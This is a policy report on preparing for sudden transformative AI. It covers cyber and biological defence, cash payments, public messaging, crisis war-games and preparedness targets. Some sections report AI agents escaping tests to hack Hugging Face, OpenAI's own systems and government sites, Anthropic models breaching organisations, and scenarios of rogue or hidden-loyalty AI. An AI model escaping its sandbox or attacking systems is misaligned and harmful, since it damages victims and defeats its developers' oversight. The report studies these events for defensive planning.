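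In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access to the programme. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* that they include suppliers of power, water and health care in more than 15 countries. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals in October and created three levels of access. The company also promised to send engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport. When it announced this, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

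Small utilities may benefit least. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji says that critical infrastructure operators find repairs very difficult, and that it is unclear how much organisations with few resources will gain. She also asks whether AI companies should decide who gets invited. A public body could instead choose organisations by how many people depend on them, which would give a small town's water company a better chance of being invited.

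In August, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left defenders about four months. The think tank proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code. It also suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws. Translation could remove many flaws without anyone having to find and report each one, although operators would still have to install the new code.

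All of this assumes a developer shares its model. If a secret project attacked without warning, older precautions would help more. An operator can keep copies of essential data offline, divide its network so an intruder cannot reach everything, and practise running equipment by hand. Services also have to prepare together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

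### Biological defence

Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. The Institute for Progress argues that AI can supply the information attackers mainly lack, but defenders mainly need factories and equipment, which take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. How much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon is disputed, and the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, but benchmarks are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

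One measure is to check orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Many American suppliers do this voluntarily. The institute wants Congress to pass a bill that would require these checks and try to limit the burden on legitimate research.

Voluntary screening of DNA orders has failed a serious test. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed in *Science* that screening programs missed many toxins that AI had redesigned, but that after an update they caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A law would have to require such updates and let suppliers warn one another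 about suspicious customers.

Pathogen monitoring helps if prevention fails. The institute proposes spending $80 million a year to add broad genetic sequencing to the existing American programmes that test travellers, wastewater and patients. Ordinary tests look for a particular germ, but broad sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ nobody was looking for.

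Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. Under the earlier break-even formula, an $80 million programme that prevented 5% of a $10 trillion loss would pay for itself if the yearly chance of that loss were above 0.016%.

There is evidence that wastewater testing works, at least for a known virus. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. London reported no cases of paralysis. In New York State that year, officials learned of the virus only after it had paralysed a man. Nobody has shown that broad sequencing would catch an engineered germ as early.

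Governments also need supplies that work against many diseases. Respirators are useful on the first day of an outbreak, months before a new vaccine is ready. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, but officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The institute recommends larger reserves, factories ready to make vaccines at short notice, and trials of equipment that cleans indoor air.

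### Income support and shared gains

A sudden release of very capable AI could put many people out of work before new jobs appeared. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. Cash payments are the fastest remedy. In March 2020, Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and tens of millions of people had the money within three weeks. People whose bank details the government didn't have often waited much longer.

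A law could make such payments start automatically, for example when unemployment rises by two percentage points in three months. Legislators would not have to agree on the cause or pass a bill during the crisis. But paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. Limiting the payments to people who had lost work would cost far less, although officials would have to check who qualified.

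OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of regular cash payments, funded in part by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent more on basic needs. This suggests that cash helps without causing most people to stop working. But the trial took place in a normal economy, so it can't show what would happen if millions of people lost their jobs at once.

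AI companies might pay some of the cost. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary future profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs little when it is made because such profits are unlikely, so a company may accept it more readily than a tax on money it has already earned.

World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.1 trillion. Suppose a company earned $2.1 trillion and owed 20% of everything above the threshold. It would pay $200 billion, or about $25 for every person on Earth. Even if all the money went to Americans, it would cover less than one month of the payments described above. Replacing lost wages would require a share much higher than 20%, and people in other countries, who might lose just as much work, would also have a claim to the money.

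A windfall clause would also pay out late, since a company has to earn and report the profits first. A secret project might use its AI to gain power and never report a large profit. A company could also try to change the terms. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its controlling nonprofit. In 2025, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. That stake may be worth more than the old arrangement, but the change shows why a windfall promise needs outside beneficiaries who can enforce it in court.

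Later proposals rely more on governments. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, to support workers and infrastructure. The following month, Anthropic published a range of policy ideas, including taxes on AI use and national funds that would own shares in AI companies. Alaska already runs a similar fund with oil money, and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A public fund that bought shares before a breakthrough would gain even from a secret project, provided it owned part of the company running the project and the company's other owners did not seize control.

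### Telling the public

An announcement of transformative AI would be hard to believe if it came only from the developer, which profits from excitement, or only from a government running the project. A joint statement by independent evaluators and legislators from rival parties would be more credible. It should explain what the system can do, who tested it and what people need to do that day.

In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents by phone that a missile was approaching. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm. An agency responsible for announcing an AI emergency should prepare a correction as well as a warning.

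Citizens can judge a claimed breakthrough by whether independent people have checked it. In 2023, Korean researchers published the recipe for LK-99, which they claimed was a room-temperature superconductor, and other laboratories had largely refuted the claim within about a month. A company with a secret model will not publish the recipe, but it can let outsiders set new problems and publish all the results, including the failures. A video of the model solving problems the company chose is much weaker evidence. A real breakthrough might still look like hype at first, so the lack of an outside test doesn't prove that a claim is false.

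AI can also imitate the people making the announcement. Officials should publish the same statement through several channels that people already know, including radio in case the internet fails. Bernardi and colleagues describe a further danger, the liar's dividend. Once people know that AI can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake. A company leader could dismiss a whistleblower's recording this way, unless investigators had secured the original files.

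Legislatures and courts need ways to keep working during a shock. During the Covid pandemic, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through colleagues, and the Supreme Court heard arguments by telephone. The House took about two months after the declaration of a national emergency to agree on its rule, which would be too slow in a sudden AI crisis. A cyberattack could also disable telephones and video calls. Legislators should agree in advance where to meet if communications fail, and keep a paper record of votes. Courts could keep printed copies of urgent case files and name judges who would be available to review emergency orders.

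### What the public knows and would accept

Most polls show more worry than enthusiasm about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Many people may therefore have trouble recognising a fake emergency announcement.

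In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The question did not mention higher prices, lost jobs or a Chinese lead in AI, any of which might have reduced support for the rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't show majority support for either policy.

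By 2026, the issue had begun to affect elections and planning decisions. The November exit poll mentioned earlier shows that many voters cared about AI and data centres, but it does not separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills. The Institute for Progress also cites a Gallup poll in which a supermajority opposed an AI data centre in their area. The institute gives neither the sample nor the question wording, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a specific offer, such as lower local taxes.

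Confidence in national cyber defences varies widely by region. A World Economic Forum survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* asked 409 people from 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. About 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond, compared with 42% in Latin America. The survey measured the opinions of people who work with these risks and did not test the defences themselves.

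None of these surveys covered what people would accept in an emergency, such as a two-week shutdown of popular AI services or higher taxes to fund cash payments. A government could ask people about this now, and describe the drawbacks of each measure as clearly as the benefits.

### Which measures need warning

The table assumes that governments and operators have prepared each measure before the shock.

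| Measure | Does it need warning of the AI project? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups and divided networks | No | Tested copies and staff who can work by hand |
| Early access for defenders | Yes, months, plus a developer willing to share | Staff and money to make repairs |
| DNA-synthesis screening | No | A law covering every supplier, and regular updates |
| Pathogen monitoring | No, because it detects the outbreak itself | A sequencing network and a plan for responding |
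| Respirator stockpiles | No | Enough supplies near the people who need them |
| Automatic cash payments | No | A legal trigger and current payment details |
| Windfall clause | No, but the money arrives late | A contract that outsiders can enforce |
| Public announcement | No, but its accuracy depends on early information | Draft messages and trusted spokespeople |

Of these measures, only early access depends heavily on warning, and it has received much of the recent attention. A planner worried about secret development should make sure it does not displace the others.

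### Facing a far stronger system

Critics object that ordinary precautions cannot stop a system far more capable than any human. It could find flaws that defenders had not thought of, attack many services at once and persuade staff to give it access. If it had full control of an automated army, backups and stockpiles would not restore the government.

However, some defences can work even when the attacker is smarter than the defenders. An AI cannot erase a disk that is disconnected and locked away unless it gets a person or a robot to reach it. A good respirator filters airborne particles regardless of who designed the virus. These barriers force an attacker to act in the physical world, which takes longer and gives people more chances to notice.

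Resilience is also useful against weaker systems. Suppose 60% of the expected loss comes from attackers whose AI is not much better than the defenders', and resilience prevents a fifth of that loss. It would then prevent 12% of the total loss even if it did nothing against stronger systems. At that rate, the $2 billion programme in the earlier example would break even at a yearly probability of about 0.17%.

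Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more basic reply in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and reject the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. If they are right, society will mostly need to defend against people using AI, and ordinary defences will remain useful. But their reply depends on a disputed prediction about the technology, so it won't reassure anyone who expects an intelligence explosion.

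Defences that rely on AI have another weakness, because the model itself may have a hidden loyalty. A power company that uses a model to protect its network should make sure its engineers can disconnect the model and keep the electricity on.

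## Testing the preparations

A power company can test whether its engineers can manage without AI by switching the AI off for an afternoon. A government has to test its preparations for discovering a secret AI project less directly, by putting officials through simulated crises and checking how quickly people noticed past AI accidents.

### RAND's crisis simulations

RAND runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI, in which players respond to an imaginary AI crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants, which works out to about 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

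*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

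The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before any Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a much faster way to trace an attack.

They also looked for things that didn't exist, such as a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. To decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Officials could write a better list now, whatever they think of the scenario.

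Another scenario comes closer to a secret project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have AGI already and asks the government for support. The players had to judge whether these claims were true and how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

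*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 119 participants, across ten runs, reacted to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This result shows what officials would most wish they had in a crisis, but not whether a surveillance system would catch the virus.

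In all these games, the players know from the start that something is wrong. After a week, the organisers of the Robot Insurgency runs also tell them who did it. The exercises therefore test how officials decide, but not whether anyone would notice a hidden project or be able to verify a claim about one. The players also differ from the people who would be in charge. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former officials, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

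A few successful exercises are weak evidence that a plan works. A plan that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten exercises in a row about 5% of the time. Comparing groups with and without a plan also takes many exercises. Suppose all four groups with a written plan reach a decision in time, and only two of four groups without one do. If the plan made no difference and six of the eight groups would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce this result 21% of the time. A single failure can be much more informative. If nobody in the room knows who can authorise an order, the plan has a gap, even if the simulated crisis was unrealistic.

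### Games with rival teams

Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers with links to Oxford and Cambridge, shows how rivals react to one another. It usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

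*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Governments were slow and mostly reactive. In the journal version, Gruetzemacher (2025) adds that American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did, yet players rarely prioritized audits that might have caught them. Governments that took strong action on AI safety early sometimes shifted to other goals a few turns later. Planners should therefore secure several years of funding while legislators are still alarmed by an incident.

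Some of these findings follow from the rules. The designers set up the game to have companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the game provides no independent evidence that real governments will fall behind. The players' secrecy is more informative because the rules allowed them to hide their work but did not require it.

The three facilitators who drew these lessons also helped design the game. Facilitators completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the findings depend partly on memory. Players mostly came from groups already interested in AI, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

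In AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player takes the part of the AI, a role Adler describes being given in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. This player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes friendly and hostile ones. Other players represent governments, AI companies and safety researchers. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable as the game goes on.

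Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably make better plans than his, so when the humans win, they have only beaten another human. The outcome also depends heavily on the premise. The humans won easily in a session where a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily in one where China was the cautious and competent power. A planner who tested a policy only under the first premise would greatly overestimate how well it works.

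### Writing the plan out as a story

A planner can also test a policy alone. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what would happen next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interests.

The group gives the example of laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its most powerful internal system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to settle whether the company should continue now. The method also exposed a mistake in the group's own draft, in which the United States and China agreed to pause before anyone had built the technology to verify a pause. The group then added a crash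 programme to develop that technology sooner.

The same test applies to the notice law suggested earlier, which would require a company to tell eight congressional leaders about a secret model within a day of telling the White House. Suppose the company obeys on a Friday in August. Congress is in recess and the leaders are in eight different places. They can't discuss classified material on their own phones, and only two of them have a technical adviser with a security clearance. When they ask for the test logs, the company's lawyers want two weeks to review them. By the time Congress sees the logs, the White House has been using the model for half a month. The law would therefore need a secure way to reach members during a recess and a deadline for handing over the logs.

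Writing a story can also mislead its author. People tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and AI Futures Project warns that a writer can become more confident while still glossing over the confusing parts. A reader objected that writers using the method assume leaders will follow their interests, when some act on ego or whim. A planner can allow for this by writing a second version in which the president or a chief executive does something foolish.

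Having an opponent read the story also helps. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the method to the group's own Plan A, but it was Forethought that worked out how little time countries would have to respond to cheating once chips had piled up. Forethought could do this because the plan contained dates and quantities, whereas a vaguer plan would have been harder to criticise without being any safer.

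### Rehearsing a rumour

*China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, is a set of written scenarios with no players. It describes what might happen if a Chinese company built GLM 6, a fictional model as capable as Claude Mythos. In one scenario, the company puts the model online for anyone to download, and both governments let it spread. In another, government ministries and large state companies get it first. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be responsible for releasing it, while the security service uses it to look for weaknesses in foreign systems. From abroad, this would look like an ordinary product delay.

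In the third outcome, the model never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours about it. ChinaTalk considers all three outcomes plausible. A story can't show how likely each one is, or how an American official would tell a true rumour from a false one.

A game could test that last point. Before each run, the organiser would toss a coin to decide whether the rumoured system existed, then give the players the leaks, chip orders and satellite pictures that might appear in that case. If the players recommended sanctions in 80% of runs with a real system and 70% of runs without one, the evidence would be having little effect on their decisions, and more of the same evidence might only make them more confident.

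AI can make the opponent in such a game less predictable. On 21 July 2026, the think tank CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees defended American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that Beijing's moves came from an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The agent focused first on West Coast ports, then on logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. It adapted to each defence, which a written script can't do. But because it learned from past operations, it may be a poor stand-in for a country with a secret system far better than anything used before.

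### How quickly people noticed the accidents of 2026

Unlike games, real incidents test how long people take to find out that something has happened. The table gives the main dates for three cases from 2026, with a dash where a date is not firmly established.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
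| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs in late May and on 27 June; traced the attack to its agents by about 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July and called the FBI before OpenAI made contact | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Incident at a Medicare portal | 18 June | — | The government learned on 10 September, 84 days later | Probably late September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | During tests dating back to April | — | — | 30 July |

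OpenAI had the first clues in the Hugging Face case. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later accepted that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

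Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. Two people told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face published this notice. OpenAI staff found clues in their company's own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. On the Sunday, agents also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

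The logs had existed all along, but people familiar with OpenAI's training told Satter and colleagues that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A rule requiring developers to keep logs will therefore achieve little unless somebody has the time and authority to act on them.

The attack was much faster than the response. Agents did much of the work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone, while about nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and the first contact between the two companies. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that when Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. Governments could fix this problem in advance by arranging for verified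 victims to get access to a suitable model within an hour.

The delay was far longer for the portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The government found out after 84 days, which is 28 times the 72 hours that New York will allow for reporting the most serious AI incidents. In the earlier example with r = 2, software becomes more than 25 times as efficient in the 84 days before the tenth doubling is complete. The public probably learned of the incident in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites over the summer, as Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

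Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest breach happened in April, the public learned of it at least three months later. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Sabin notes that both disclosures came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. One victim's complaint may have prompted other developers to check their records or publish what they already knew.

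A secret breakthrough would have no victim to report it. Hugging Face had its own logs, a reason to investigate and the freedom to publish without asking OpenAI. If a company's new model tripled the speed of its research, outsiders would see no damage to investigate. Staff would be best placed to notice, but they might well be pleased and would have good reasons to keep quiet.

Without Hugging Face, the only events in the July timeline would be a team noticing something in May and staff deciding in June to carry on. OpenAI might still have found the evidence in its logs, but nobody can say when. Nine days is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long a developer's hidden breakthrough would take to come to light. Even 84 days may be optimistic, because the Medicare incident also involved a system outside the developer's control.

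### Targets that a planner can measure

Games mostly test judgment, but a government can test the rest of its response with unannounced drills. An inspector general could send an invented whistleblower report to the office that receives warnings and record how many hours pass before a technical evaluator reads it. A few senior officials would have to know about the drill, so that nobody shuts down a real company because of it. To test chip tracking, an auditor could delete 50 of the 10,000 entries in a copy of the register and ask inspectors to find the chips that are no longer listed. If they found 45, the rough detection rate would be 90%.

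The targets should be based on the size of the danger. The hidden site in the earlier example had 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips counts as roughly one H100, a government would have to account for 99.5% of them to leave fewer than 100,000 missing. Epoch AI's count covers about 78%.

Staffing targets can come from a similar calculation. Keeping three evaluators on duty around the clock takes 504 hours a week, or 12.6 people working 40 hours each. If leave and training take up a fifth of their time, the team needs 16 people. All 16 must have security clearances before the crisis, because vetting could easily take longer than the emergency.

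CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release. For verification, three days is also a reasonable target for a first judgment on a secret system, although evaluators would first need access to it. The Commerce Department took about two weeks to review Claude Fable 5, even though the model was public and its developer cooperated.

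| Target | Does any government meet it? |
|---|---|
| Developers report a serious incident within 24 hours | Partly. California requires this if death or serious injury is imminent |
| The office that receives a warning passes it to technical evaluators within 24 hours | Not known |
| Evaluators give a first judgment within three days and a fuller one within 14 | Not known |
| Officials can account for 99.5% of frontier AI chips | Not known; the best public count, by a private group, reaches 78% |
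| At least 16 evaluators have clearances and training, and each of the eight congressional leaders has a cleared technical adviser | Not known |
| The officials who would decide have taken part in an exercise within the past six months | Partly. Members of two House committees did so in July 2026, but on a cyberattack during a Taiwan crisis |
| The other government answers a monthly test message within an hour | Not known |

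A legal deadline counts only as partial success, because a company can miss it. The target for exercises also needs a date and a list of names. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI security scenarios in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. That was more than a year ago, and officials who took part may have changed jobs since.

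Offices can also meet a target without doing the work behind it. An office could pass on every warning within 24 hours by forwarding all of them unread, which would overwhelm the evaluators. The drills should therefore mix one well-documented report with many weak ones and measure how long the evaluators take to find it.
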